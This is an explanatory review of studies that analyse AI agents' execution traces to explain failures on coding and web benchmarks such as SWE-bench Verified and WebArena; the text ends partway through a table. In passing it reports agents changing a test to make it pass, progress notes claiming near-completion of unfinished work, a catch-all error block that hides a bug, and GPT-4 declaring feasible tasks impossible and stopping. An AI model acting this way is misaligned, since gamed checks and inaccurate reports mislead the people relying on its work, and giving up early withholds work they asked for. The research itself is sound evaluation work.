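# What agent execution traces reveal about failures on software and web benchmarks

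## How agent runs are recorded and how failures are labelled

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) running inside a program that lets it take actions, such as opening files, running commands and clicking on web pages. Researchers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an evaluator that automatically checks each result. The usual score is the share of tasks that pass, which doesn't show why the others failed. To find out, researchers read the execution trace, the ordered log of what the model wrote, the actions it took and the results of those actions during a single run. Many papers call this log a trajectory.

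The program around the model supplies its tools, instructions and the loop in which it works. Papers call this program a framework, scaffold or harness. A configuration is one particular model in one particular framework.

### Three benchmarks and their checks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests) that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code. The evaluator then runs two groups of tests, neither of which the agent sees. The fail-to-pass tests were added with the developers' own fix; they fail on the old code and must pass after the agent's edit. The pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing, which catches edits that break something else. The task counts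 as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

The benchmark also stores the developers' fix, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls the gold patch. Scoring doesn't use this patch, so an agent can fix the bug differently and still pass if its fix passes the tests.

"Verified" refers to a screening by 93 software developers, who checked 1,699 tasks from the original, larger SWE-bench for vague issue texts and for tests that would reject valid fixes. Three developers judged each task, and a severe complaint from any one of them removed it. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the final 500 from the remainder. The annotators estimated that someone who knows the code would need under 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 and more than an hour for only 45.

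WebArena tests agents in a browser, on websites that the experimenters host: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a Reddit-style forum, the code-hosting software GitLab and a map. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) used 165 tasks and reset the sites before each evaluation, so that every configuration started with the same stored data. One task asks for the three best-selling products of January 2023. An agent can answer it by opening the shop's bestseller report, setting the period to "month", entering the first and last day of January and reading off three rows. The evaluator then compares the agent's answer with a stored one. For other tasks, it checks the address of the agent's final page or the data on the site, for example whether an order has really changed. Each check can go wrong in its own way. For example, the evaluator can reject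 an answer with the right content because of its wording.

Terminal-Bench adds command-line work well beyond fixing Python bugs, such as administering a system, processing data or training a model. Each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated software environment) and a set of tests. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) chose it for *Failure as a Process* partly because the tests check only the container's final state, so agents may take any route and get no credit for intermediate steps.

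Terminal-Bench's task list has changed a good deal. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists five releases, from 80 tasks in May 2025 to 66 in version 4.0 of August 2026. For 4.0, the maintainers raised the time limit to eight hours for every task and removed eight tasks, two of them because all the latest models solved them in five out of five attempts. When the first digit of the version number changes, everyone has to rerun their agents. Scores on versions 2 and 4 are therefore results on different benchmarks.

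### Scores in late 2026

The top scores on SWE-bench Verified are near the maximum. In a June 2026 table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' own documents, Anthropic's Mythos 5 reaches 95.5% and its Fable 5 reaches 95.0%. Terminal-Bench 4.0 still leaves room for improvement. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%.

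Web tasks look harder, though the comparison is rough. The best configuration Gan and colleagues tested, GPT 5.5 with two added aids and a limit of 25 actions, passed 30.91% of WebArena-Lite tasks by the automatic check and 38.18% after people reviewed the failures. They were studying evaluation rather than trying to get the highest possible score, so a better-equipped agent could well score higher.

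Most published studies of failure worked with much weaker agents than these. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 traces from 19 configurations that scored between 15.1% and 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified. All 19 failed on the same 55 tasks. A model that scores 95.5% fails on only about 23 tasks, so it must solve more than half of those 55. On Terminal-Bench, Zhao and colleagues studied seven models of the Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 5 generation, and 610 of their 1,794 usable runs succeeded. Each study's failure rates describe only the models and tasks it tested.

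A model's score also depends on the framework it ran in. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, depending on the framework. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly after the group upgraded its framework, environments and token limits together in February 2026. For Terminal-Bench, Epoch AI reports results only for combinations of a model and an agent program. SWE-bench's own site has a separate "Bash Only" ranking that runs every model in the same minimal framework, so that readers can compare the models alone.

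### The agent loop and what its log leaves out

At the start of a run, the framework sends the model the task, instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text and one action, such as a command that searches the code for a function name. The framework carries out the action, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which picks its next action. This continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or text.

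One turn of the loop is a step, and a trace is the sequence of steps. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as N steps followed by an outcome, either resolved or failed. Each step i is a triple ⟨θᵢ, aᵢ, oᵢ⟩ of the model's reasoning (θ), its action (a) and the environment's response (o). Other papers call these thought, action and observation. In the web runs of Gan and colleagues, an action can be as small as a click on element 549 of the page. For each action, the log records the page's address, a simplified version of the page's content, whether the action executed, and screenshots from before and after.

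Some frameworks have no open-ended loop. Agentless, for instance, works through fixed stages in which it narrows the search from file to function to line, then writes a patch and tests it. Ma and colleagues count each stage as one step, so they avoid comparing step counts between Agentless and frameworks that loop.

The reasoning θ is the part most often absent. Ma and colleagues include it only "when exposed by the framework", and several commercial providers return a summary of their models' reasoning or nothing at all. Such a log shows that the agent opened one file and then edited another, without a word on why. (Where the text exists, it may still be a poor guide to what drove the action.)

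Logs also lack a common format. Ma and colleagues needed 45 parsers to read traces from 43 frameworks, and they dropped submissions that contained only the final patch or that they could not divide into steps. Leaderboard submissions usually hold one run per task, so it is impossible to tell whether an agent that failed would have succeeded on a second try. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge this limit in their own data.

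Labelled data can also leave out runs that crash. Zhao and colleagues planned to run 240 tasks with 21 configurations, for a total of 5,040 runs. Of these, 1,197 stopped abnormally or never finished, mainly because of the infrastructure or the harness, and the study excluded them. This is reasonable for a study of agent behaviour, since incomplete logs can't be annotated, but it removed many of the cases in which the surrounding software was most plainly at fault.

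### Two runs at django-15863

The task django-15863 shows what a trace adds to a score. Django is a Python toolkit for building websites, and its `floatformat` function rounds numbers for display. The task is to fix a reported loss of precision when the function is used on Python's exact decimal numbers. The reference patch changes one line, but three of the 19 configurations that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied failed on the task.

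In two runs compared within the same framework, SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and GPT-4 took 36. Claude browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit to the source with no syntax errors, checked the result several times and submitted a fix that passed. GPT-4 also found the right file, but it edited the file repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

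To compare thousands of such runs, Mehtiyev and Assunção turn every action into one of 13 symbols. Each symbol combines what the agent did with what the environment returned.

| Kind of action | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Locating code | Lb for browsing a whole file, Lt for reading a chosen part of one, and a separate symbol for a search |
| Patching | P for a clean edit, Ps for an edit followed by a syntax error, Pi for an edit followed by an import error, Pr for another edit to a file the agent has already edited |
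| Validating | Vp for a test run without errors, Vf for a failed test, Ve for a test run that hits a runtime error, Vr for a script that reproduces the bug |
| Everything else | E for installing or building software, G for general actions such as changing directory or submitting |

In outline, the successful run is coded as Lb, Vr, P, Vp, G, with the reading and checking stages repeated. Where Claude checked its edit by rerunning the reproduction script, the symbol would be Vr again. GPT-4's run is mostly repeated Ps, with 28 syntax errors in 36 actions. It has no Vp or Vf from the project's tests because GPT-4 never ran them.

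The second half of each symbol matters most here because earlier schemes, as Mehtiyev and Assunção describe them, coded only the agent's actions and so did not distinguish a clean edit from a broken one. The same contrast appears in another pair of runs they compare, on the task astropy-13579, where both runs took 32 steps. Kimi K2 in the CodeSweep framework began with four Lb steps, produced a series of failing patches and eventually reached a Vp. GPT-4 in SWE-agent patched on its first step and then cycled between P and Ve without recovering.

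The code leaves out the content, so a tidy edit is labelled P whether it changes the right function or the wrong one. To find out whether the agent misunderstood the bug, a reader has to go back to the full trace or the patch.

### Four ways to label a failure

In the oldest method, a researcher reads a sample of failed runs, notes in free words what went wrong, groups the notes into categories and applies the categories to the remaining runs. Gan and colleagues did this for 102 failed GPT 5.5 runs, using 16 categories that include scrolling back and forth, answering too early, clicks that change nothing and forms left incomplete. They gave the most weight to the stored state of the website, then to the screenshots, and the least to the model's own progress notes, because those notes sometimes recorded a task as nearly complete when a form was still unsaved. Each run got one main label, with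 secondary problems described in a free-text note. This keeps the counts simple but leaves the secondary problems out of them.

Studies also differ on which error in a run annotators should label. Gan and colleagues look for the "first consequential error", the earliest one that materially lowers the chance of finishing within the remaining actions. Zhao and colleagues look for the decisive error, the one an annotator judges to have determined the failure after viewing the run as a whole. For example, an agent on the bestseller task might spend ten of its 15 actions scrolling, then enter February's dates by mistake and submit the result. An annotator might well label the scrolling under the first definition and the dates under the second. Two studies could therefore report different leading causes of failure for identical runs.

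Labelling with fixed rules is faster. Text patterns determine the 13 symbols, so an edit followed by the word "SyntaxError" is labelled Ps without human judgement. Ma and colleagues sort actions into six types by matching them against 97 tool calls and 87 shell commands, and they find errors by searching the environment's responses for 15 kinds of message. This let them cover 64,380 runs, too many for a team to read. Such rules detect surface events exactly but don't account for their purpose. For example, a script that reproduces a bug is supposed to produce an error, but a crude rule would count that error against the agent. The separate symbol Vr avoids this problem if the script has a recognisable name, such as one beginning with "reproduce".

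For software tasks, researchers can also compare the agent's patch with the developers' reference patch. Mehtiyev and Assunção did this for 12 small tasks that none of their configurations solved, to see whether the agent had found the right file and what it changed there. The comparison is easy to repeat, but a patch can differ from the reference without being wrong.

The newest method uses an LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's trace. Zhao and colleagues used one only to draft labels. Their runs contained more than 63,000 steps, too many to annotate from scratch, so Claude Opus 4.6 proposed labels with supporting evidence. Two people then reviewed each complete trace and decided every label. Other teams accepted the model's labels as final. Gan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which LLM judges favoured their own outputs, were influenced by the order of the options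 or gave inconsistent answers.

### Measuring agreement

Labels are worth little if a second labeller would have chosen different ones, so most studies have some runs labelled twice and report the agreement. A plain percentage flatters the labellers, because two people will match on some runs by luck, and more often when one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

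Here pₒ is the share of runs on which the two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators sort 100 failed runs into "wrong place" and "wrong fix". Both choose "wrong fix" for 60 runs and "wrong place" for 20, and they disagree on the other 20, ten in each direction. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each annotator chose "wrong fix" 70 times and "wrong place" 30 times, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Kappa can be much lower at the same observed agreement if the labels are less evenly split. If both annotators choose "wrong fix" for 80 runs and disagree on the same 20 as before, observed agreement is still 0.80, but chance agreement rises to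 0.82 and kappa falls to about −0.11.

Zhao and colleagues report kappas between 0.78 and 0.94, depending on the label. Ma and colleagues report more than 0.85 for their rules, measured against 500 hand-labelled steps. The second task is much easier, since recognising a search command takes less judgement than deciding which step caused a run to fail. Zhao and colleagues' figures may also be inflated, because an LLM drafted the labels before the annotators saw the runs, and a shared draft can pull two people towards the same answer. Kappa measures only consistency, so two annotators who share a mistaken idea of what went wrong will still score very well.

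### Model, framework or benchmark

Researchers disagree about whose fault a labelled failure is. GPT-4 failed on django-15863 where Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in the same framework, which seems to put the fault with the model. However, Claude's success may partly reflect its instructions, since SWE-agent told it to read the code, reproduce the error, edit and rerun the script, which are almost exactly the stages it went through. Mehtiyev and Assunção also caution that their runs date from different times and that differences in editing tools may influence behaviour, which could matter for a run full of broken edits.

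One study concludes from all its data that the model is the main factor in which tasks an agent solves. Across 126 configurations, Ma and colleagues find that differences in how run length relates to success are explained far more by the framework than by the model. Gan and colleagues show that some recorded failures were successes that the evaluator missed. The dispute is therefore over how much of the fault lies with the model, the framework and the benchmark, and whether anyone can work that out from a trace alone.

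## The view that coding agents find the right code and then get the fix wrong

A coding agent has to find the code that causes a bug, a step called localization, and then change it correctly. On one view, current agents usually find the code and then write a bad fix. If so, better search tools would help little, and most of the room for improvement is in how the model reasons about code it has already opened. The idea goes back at least to 2024, when the SWE-agent paper used an LLM to label the agent's failed runs and found that wrong fixes were the most common problem.

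### Reading 150 failures by hand

In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied OpenHands, Anthropic's Tools + Claude and the fixed pipeline Agentless on SWE-bench Verified, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At least one of the three failed on 329 of the 500 tasks, and four annotators analysed a random sample of 150 of these. Two people labelled each case, and their agreement (kappa) was between 0.72 and 0.77 for both the type of failure and the step at which the decisive failure emerged. The work took about 720 hours and produced 342 labelled failures in nine categories.

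| Stage | Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Misleading issue | The agent edits where the bug report suggests, and the suggestion is wrong |
| Localization | Superficial matching | It follows a keyword, code example or error message to the wrong place |
| Repair | Fix strategy | The fix covers only the reported case, hides the symptom or rebuilds code that already exists |
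| Repair | Implementation details | The plan is sound, but the new code has a logic or data error or breaks an outside tool's conventions |
| Repair | Incomplete repair | The agent changes one place and leaves related code as it was |
| Repair | Issue interference | The agent copies a flawed fix from the bug report |
| Checking | Reproduction or verification | The agent's tests don't run or check too little, or it misreads the result |
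| Checking | Iteration anomalies | It repeats one edit, jumps between unrelated plans or changes a test to make it pass |
| Checking | Context amnesia | It loses track of the goal or of its own earlier edits |

The cases that best fit this view are in the repair categories. In django-11239, the agent had to pass encryption settings from Django to psql, PostgreSQL's command-line program. It extracted the right settings and passed them as command-line arguments, but psql reads them from environment variables. In django-16938, two database options conflicted and raised an error. The agent wrapped the line in a `try` block that ignored every error, which stopped the crash without resolving the conflict.

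Liu and colleagues conclude that implementing the fix is the main bottleneck across all the settings they examined. The annotators also wrote down a cause for each failure. They put about 65% down to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the environment, such as tests that wouldn't start. (On Terminal-Bench, too, the most common decisive error was a reasoning error, acting on a false premise.)

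Their results on easy tasks fit the view less well. Among tasks that a developer could finish in under 15 minutes, 41% of OpenHands' failures and 39% of Tools + Claude's involved localization. In sympy-12420, for example, the agent saw a crash in `radsimp.py` and patched that file, but the fault was in another file that passed it an empty value. On harder tasks, the share of localization failures generally fell, and checking and revising became the main problem. Failures of this kind rose from 27% of OpenHands' failures on easy tasks to 64% on hard ones. Agentless had a localization error in 51.3% of its failed tasks.

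To test whether better reasoning would let OpenHands solve tasks it had failed, Liu and colleagues added a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a reviewer. The working agent had to explain to the reviewer how it understood the bug and planned to fix it, and the reviewer also checked the run at intervals. The two agents solved 24 of the 108 sampled tasks that OpenHands had failed. In django-11239, before the agent had written any code, the reviewer pointed out that psql needed environment variables.

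The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewer's instructions listed the failure categories, which the annotators had built partly from these same runs, and the comparison did not include a plain second attempt by the original agent. The result for the stronger model is also hard to reconcile with the public leaderboard. Liu and colleagues report that OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet solved only 7 of the 108 (6%). On the leaderboard, OpenHands scored 53.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 70.4% with Claude 4 Sonnet, so the newer model must have solved at least 37% of the tasks that the older one failed. Their baseline probably ran under tighter limits than the leaderboard entry.

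### Which files the final patches change

An easier way to test the view is to compare each failed patch with the reference patch. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) count a file match when the agent's patch changes every file that the reference patch changes, even if it also changes others. Their headline result is that agents identify the right files in 72–81% of failed traces, but that range comes only from SWE-bench Lite.

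| Framework and model | Failed patches with a file match, Lite | Failed patches with a file match, Verified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.8% | 62.7% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 81.4% | 59.3% |
| Prometheus, GPT-4o (Lite) or Devstral Medium (Verified) | 72.5% | 67.1% |

On Verified, between a third and two fifths of the failed patches missed at least one file. In some of these cases, the agent may have found the main file and missed a smaller change elsewhere, since some Verified fixes span several files. Most failed patches covered all the right files, so the result supports the view, though by a smaller margin than the headline suggests.

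The match with the reference patch is much weaker at the level of functions. Only 14–16% of failed patches on Verified change every function that the reference patch changes, but the figure for successful patches is only 28–32%. Agents often fix the bug without changing all of those functions, so missing some of them is weak evidence of why a run failed.

### Splitting a run into search, reading and editing

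A final patch doesn't show what the agent looked at or what it tried and abandoned. A 2026 analysis of 16,758 traces therefore follows each run through three stages: opening files, reading functions and editing functions. It covers seven models from the GPT-5 and Qwen3 families in three frameworks (SWE-agent, OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent). The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and from PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and Python.

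For each stage, let G be the set of files or functions that the reference patch changes, and A the set that the agent opened, read or edited. Then:

precision = |G ∩ A| / |A|

recall = |G ∩ A| / |G|

Precision is the share of the places an agent reached that were right, and recall is the share of the right places that it reached. Suppose the reference patch changes two functions in one file. An agent opens eight files, including the right one, so its search recall is 1 and its search precision is 1/8, or 0.125. It reads 40 functions, including both of the right ones, so its read recall is 1 and its read precision is 2/40, or 0.05. It then edits one right function and one wrong one, so its edit recall and edit precision are both 0.5.

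Precision that low is normal. Averaged over its runs, SWE-agent has a search precision of 0.12 and a read precision of 0.05, because agents look at far more code than they need to change. The analysis therefore sorts failures by recall alone. Each failed run gets the label of the earliest stage at which its recall falls below 0.5:

- **Search:** the agent opened less than half of the reference files.
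- **Read:** it opened enough files but read less than half of the reference functions.
- **Edit target:** it read enough functions but edited less than half of them.
- **Edit quality:** it edited at least half of the reference functions, and the run still failed.

The agent in the example would count as an edit-quality failure, just over the line.

In SWE-agent, poor edit quality accounted for 65–69% of failures on SWE-bench Verified for the five stronger models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-Coder-480B, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3-235B). In OpenHands the range was 61–68%. The smallest models did not fit this pattern. In SWE-agent, 41% of Qwen3-8B's failures occurred at the search stage, compared with 7% of GPT-5's. The pattern was also weaker in LiveSWEAgent, which works entirely through shell commands. Poor edit quality accounted for only 33% and 40% of the two Qwen3-Coder models' failures there.

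The researchers also tested localization by having SWE-agent confirm that a file was relevant whenever GPT-5 opened one from the reference patch, which happened on 490 of the 500 tasks. GPT-5's score rose from 66.0% to 70.6%. About 29% of the tasks still failed even with this help, which no agent would have in practice, so doubt about which file mattered explains only a small part of the failures for this configuration. A second version instead confirmed files that at least three of the six other models had opened. It raised the score by 3 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

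### What goes wrong after the agent reaches the code

The edit-quality group for SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified contains 914 failures across all seven models. A fixed rule sorts them by how much the agent's edits overlap with the reference patch and how often the agent edited the right file.

| Type of failure | Share of the 914 |
|---|---|
| Coherence collapse: repeated edits that never come close to the reference patch | 29.1% |
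| Coherence collapse: an edit close to the reference patch, later overwritten or spoiled | 10.6% |
| Semantic error: the right place but the wrong logic | 33.0% |
| The right file but the wrong function | 17.6% |
| Only part of the fix | 7.9% |
| No attempt to edit the right file | 1.8% |

The term "coherence collapse" covers agents that reach the right code and then lose track of the fix. In django-11848, GPT-5 had to correct how Django interprets two-digit years in dates. It edited the right file twice, but neither edit contained the necessary logic. Two more edits failed because the text they were meant to replace was no longer there. GPT-5 then stopped working on that file, and its final patch changed an unrelated file that handles database migrations.

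Qwen3-32B came closer on django-15277, where the fix is to add a length check to a text field only if the field has a maximum length. At step 34 the model made exactly the edit in the reference patch. Fourteen steps later it tried to make the same fix again, but replaced a larger block of code and deleted a neighbouring line that the field needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

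The researchers found five runs like this, in which the agent made an edit that matched the reference patch apart from spacing and later lost it. They submitted the five discarded edits to the benchmark's tests, and all five passed, as expected, since the reference patch passes by design. These runs show that the agents had found a working fix, which can't be seen from a final score.

It is uncertain how common this is. The rule put 97 runs in the "overwritten or spoiled" group because their edits overlapped with more than half of the reference patch. Only five of those edits matched the patch exactly and another 25 closely, so at most about 3% of the 914 runs had a nearly complete copy of the reference fix and lost it. The researchers suggest that frameworks save any edit that passes the tests. But an agent can't see the benchmark's tests, so it would need good tests of its own to know which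 edit to save.

The larger group, with repeated edits, is harder to interpret. The rule puts a run in this group if the agent edited the right file three or more times and the edits have little in common with the reference patch. An agent that worked steadily towards a different fix and made one mistake could get the same label as one that was editing without direction. A second researcher labelled 100 of the failures without seeing the rule's output, and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.80 across three broad groups. In all ten cases where the groups differed, the researcher had chosen coherence collapse and the rule had not. The rule may therefore undercount coherence collapse, although the total ranged from 36% to 56% depending on the rule's cut-offs.

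### Twelve small fixes that no agent made

The most concrete support for this view comes from tasks that every agent fails even though the fix is tiny. Mehtiyev and Assunção looked for such tasks in traces from 19 agent configurations, which cover eight frameworks and 14 models or model combinations. Nearly all the configurations attempted all 500 tasks. Of these tasks, 29 were solved by every configuration, 416 by only some, and 55 by none. Twelve of the 55 unsolved tasks have a reference patch that changes one file and at most ten lines. Human annotators had estimated that four of the twelve would take less than 15 minutes and the rest between 15 minutes and an hour.

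Mehtiyev and Assunção read the best-performing agents' traces for all twelve. The agent found the file in the reference patch every time and edited it in ten cases. They conclude that in ten of the twelve, the agent made its change at the wrong level of the program. In django-11477, for example, it changed the code that calls a function, while the reference patch changes the function itself. In django-14792, it changed the code that uses a value rather than the code that produces it. One of the other two failures came from a lack of knowledge about TeX, the typesetting language. In the other, the agent abandoned a correct fix partway through, much like the runs that lost a good edit.

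Their main example is matplotlib-23476, a bug in a Python library for drawing charts. Each Matplotlib figure stores its resolution in dots per inch (DPI). On high-resolution screens, such as those of recent Macs, the library doubles this number for display and keeps the original separately. The bug appears when a user saves a figure with Python's `pickle` module and loads it again. The saved copy contains the doubled number, and loading it on the same kind of screen doubles it again. A figure at 200 DPI goes to 400, then 800, and so on with each save and load.

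The reference patch adds three lines to `__getstate__`, the method that prepares a figure for saving, so that it saves the original DPI. The best agent ran for 61 steps. It found `figure.py`, which contains this method, and worked out that the DPI was doubling. It then tried to stop the doubling by editing four files that control how matplotlib draws on different systems. But doubling the DPI for display is normal on these screens, and the bug is that matplotlib saves the doubled value.

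Whether this run counts as a localization success depends on how localization is defined. Mehtiyev and Assunção count it as one because the agent opened the right file and understood the symptom. In the three-stage analysis, it would be an edit-target failure because the agent edited none of the code in the reference patch. Majgaonkar and colleagues would record a file miss. All three descriptions are accurate. The agent lacked a correct idea of which part of the program was responsible, which could be called either poor localization or poor reasoning about the fix.

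The same kind of mistake occurs on tasks that some agents solve. In django-11964, a value from a fixed list of choices had the wrong type. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe how Prometheus fixed it by changing how such values turn into text. SWE-agent and OpenHands both reproduced the bug but then reworked how Django builds the list or handles database fields.

The twelve tasks are still a special selection, because Mehtiyev and Assunção chose only tasks that every configuration failed. Such tasks are also more likely to have faulty tests. Compared with 25 equally small tasks that every configuration solved, the twelve showed no significant difference in patch size. The clearest difference was in the number of fail-to-pass tests, which averaged 2.42 for the unsolved tasks and 1.24 for the solved ones. The study compared 90 features, so four or five would look significant by chance at the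 usual 0.05 threshold. The difference in tests is stronger evidence than that (p < 0.001), but its cause is unclear. The additional tests may require a more general fix, or they may check behaviour that the bug report never mentioned.

Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that larger models may not be enough to fix this problem. Newer models have since solved many of the 55 tasks, but it isn't clear from their overall scores whether the twelve are among them.

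### How much the edit-quality label can support

A failed run is labelled "edit quality" when the other three labels don't apply, and at that point nobody has checked whether the fix was what went wrong. A run can get this label even if the agent edited only half of the right functions. When the researchers raised that cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of failed runs with this label fell from 65–69% to 53–59% for the five stronger models in SWE-agent.

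The more detailed sorting also conflicts with the label. A run enters the group only if the agent edited at least half of the reference functions, yet the later rule classifies 17.6% of the 914 runs as editing the wrong function and 1.8% as never trying to edit the right file. For those runs, one of the two measurements must be wrong. Leaving them out lowers the share for the five stronger models to about 53–56% of their failures, which is still a majority but a much narrower one.

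A deeper problem is that the reference patch is only one possible fix. Liu and colleagues looked at 13 tasks that Agentless solved and that developers had fixed by changing several files. In 12 of them, Agentless passed the tests after changing a single file. When a run fails, comparing it with the reference patch can't distinguish an agent that never found relevant code from one that was writing a reasonable fix elsewhere and made a mistake in it. Both are counted as failures to find the right code, so the comparison undercounts failures caused by bad edits.

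It is unclear how often valid fixes differ in location, because studies report conflicting results. The three-stage analysis covered 350 tasks that at least two models had solved. On 93.7% of them, all the successful models changed exactly the same functions, and only 8.6% of successful runs had an edit recall below 0.8. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that about 70% of successful patches on the same benchmark missed at least one reference function. Differences between the models can't explain a gap that large. It is more likely that the two studies assign changed lines to functions in different ways. Until someone reconciles the methods, results about files are safer to rely on than results about functions.

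The results also depend on which code counts as relevant. A second version of the three-stage analysis used a wider set, adding the functions that directly call the changed ones or that the changed ones call. The typical set grew from one file to about twelve. Few agents open that many of the related files, even when they succeed, so almost all failures were then classified as search failures. The narrow set is the more sensible choice because an agent has to edit that code to reproduce the fix. But an agent may also need to read the surrounding code to understand the bug, and the narrow set doesn't measure whether it did.

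### Other languages and familiar code

On PolyBench the pattern reverses. The table gives the share of each model's failures in SWE-agent, with edit-target failures making up the rest.

| Model | Search or read, SWE-bench | Edit quality, SWE-bench | Search or read, PolyBench | Edit quality, PolyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11% | 68% | 60% | 31% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 69% | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 20% | 67% | 68% | 21% |
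| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23% | 67% | 63% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 65% | 64% | 25% |

OpenHands shows the same reversal, with edit-quality shares of 28–34% for these models on PolyBench. The size of the fixes can't explain it, since the average patch changes 38 lines in 1.6 files on PolyBench and 42 lines in 1.4 files on SWE-bench. PolyBench adds three programming languages, and the software that extracts function names may work less well on some of them. This could inflate read failures, but it wouldn't affect search failures, which depend only on files. GPT-5's search-failure share still rose from 7% to 19%.

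Another possible explanation is that the models' training data included both the code of the SWE-bench projects and the fixes. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as mostly simple bugs in a small set of well-known repositories. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of concerns that models had trained on the benchmark, and Anthropic screens out tasks that show signs of memorization.

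Two studies tested whether models can name the faulty file without looking at any code. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, 2025) gave models only the issue text, and they named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% on tasks from other repositories. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) found that two Claude models were about three times better at finding relevant files on SWE-bench Verified than on two other sets of Python tasks. An agent that can guess the file from the issue text has little searching to do. Some of the difference may come from the issues themselves, since one that names a module makes the file easier to guess.

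Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, avoided that problem by disguising the SWE-bench repositories and keeping the tasks the same. They reworded the issue, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered the code within files and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. For instance, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere the agent looks. They then ran four models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal framework.

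Every model did worse. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT 5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which the study tested only on the 300 tasks with the clearest signs of memorization, fell from 56.7% to 42.3%. New names caused most of the drop. On their own, they lowered the scores of the three models tested that way by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue made almost no difference. The agents also took many more steps. For the two models with a breakdown of the extra actions, more than 80% of those actions were navigating, searching, reading and running small probes of the code.

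On django-11999, an agent working with the original names searched for a familiar pattern, found the right file at once and finished in 37 actions. With the disguised names, it took 217 actions to produce the same patch.

New names might make code harder to follow, whether or not a model has seen it before. `LedgerSuite`, for example, is a poor name for a database query class. Chen and colleagues checked for this with 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The disguise left the model's score unchanged at 17.27% and increased its actions by only 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. The difference in actions is good evidence that familiarity matters. The unchanged score is weaker evidence, because 17.27% is only 19 tasks, and the same proportional drop as on SWE-bench would have meant losing only four or five of them.

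Familiarity therefore probably makes localization look easier on SWE-bench than it would be in a company's private code. It can't be the only reason, since DeepSeek-v4-Flash still solved two thirds of the disguised tasks. These results also don't show how much of the PolyBench gap familiarity explains, because Chen and colleagues counted passes and actions but didn't sort the failures by stage, and the three-stage results for PolyBench don't separate Python from the other languages. Counting failures by stage in the disguised repositories would be the most direct test, because the bugs and the language would stay the same and only the familiar names and layout would change.

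## The view that web agents fail after reaching the right page

For a web agent, the equivalent of localization is finding the page with the information or form it needs. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues introduced WebArena in 2023, they described a more basic problem in their error analysis, which was that GPT-4 often declared feasible tasks impossible and stopped. This happened partly because the prompt included an instruction to give up if the agent believed a task couldn't be done.

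Later agents get much further, and on one view they usually reach the right page but then misread it, overlook a condition in the task or stop at the wrong moment. If so, most of the room for improvement is in what agents do on the page rather than in navigation. The main evidence comes from two agents that had help with navigation. A study of tasks spread over several pages found nearly the opposite.

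### Two agents with help finding pages

*WebNavigator* (2026) describes an agent that works from a map of each website. Before the agent attempts any task, a program clicks through the site and stores a screenshot of every page state it finds, along with the clicks that lead there. The map of WebArena's GitLab site has 838 page states and took more than five hours to build. During a task, the agent describes the page it needs, such as one for editing product information. A search returns the 30 closest screenshots, a second model picks one, and the program follows the shortest path to it. From there, the agent clicks and types for itself.

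With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this agent solved 63.3% of WebArena's 812 tasks. The researchers read every failed trace and gave it one of four labels.

| Label | What it covers | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The agent reached the target page, then gave a wrong or badly formatted answer, missed a condition or misjudged whether it had finished | 58.7% |
| Retrieval | The second model picked the wrong page or none | 12.4% |
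| Step limit | The agent used up its 20 steps | 9.1% |
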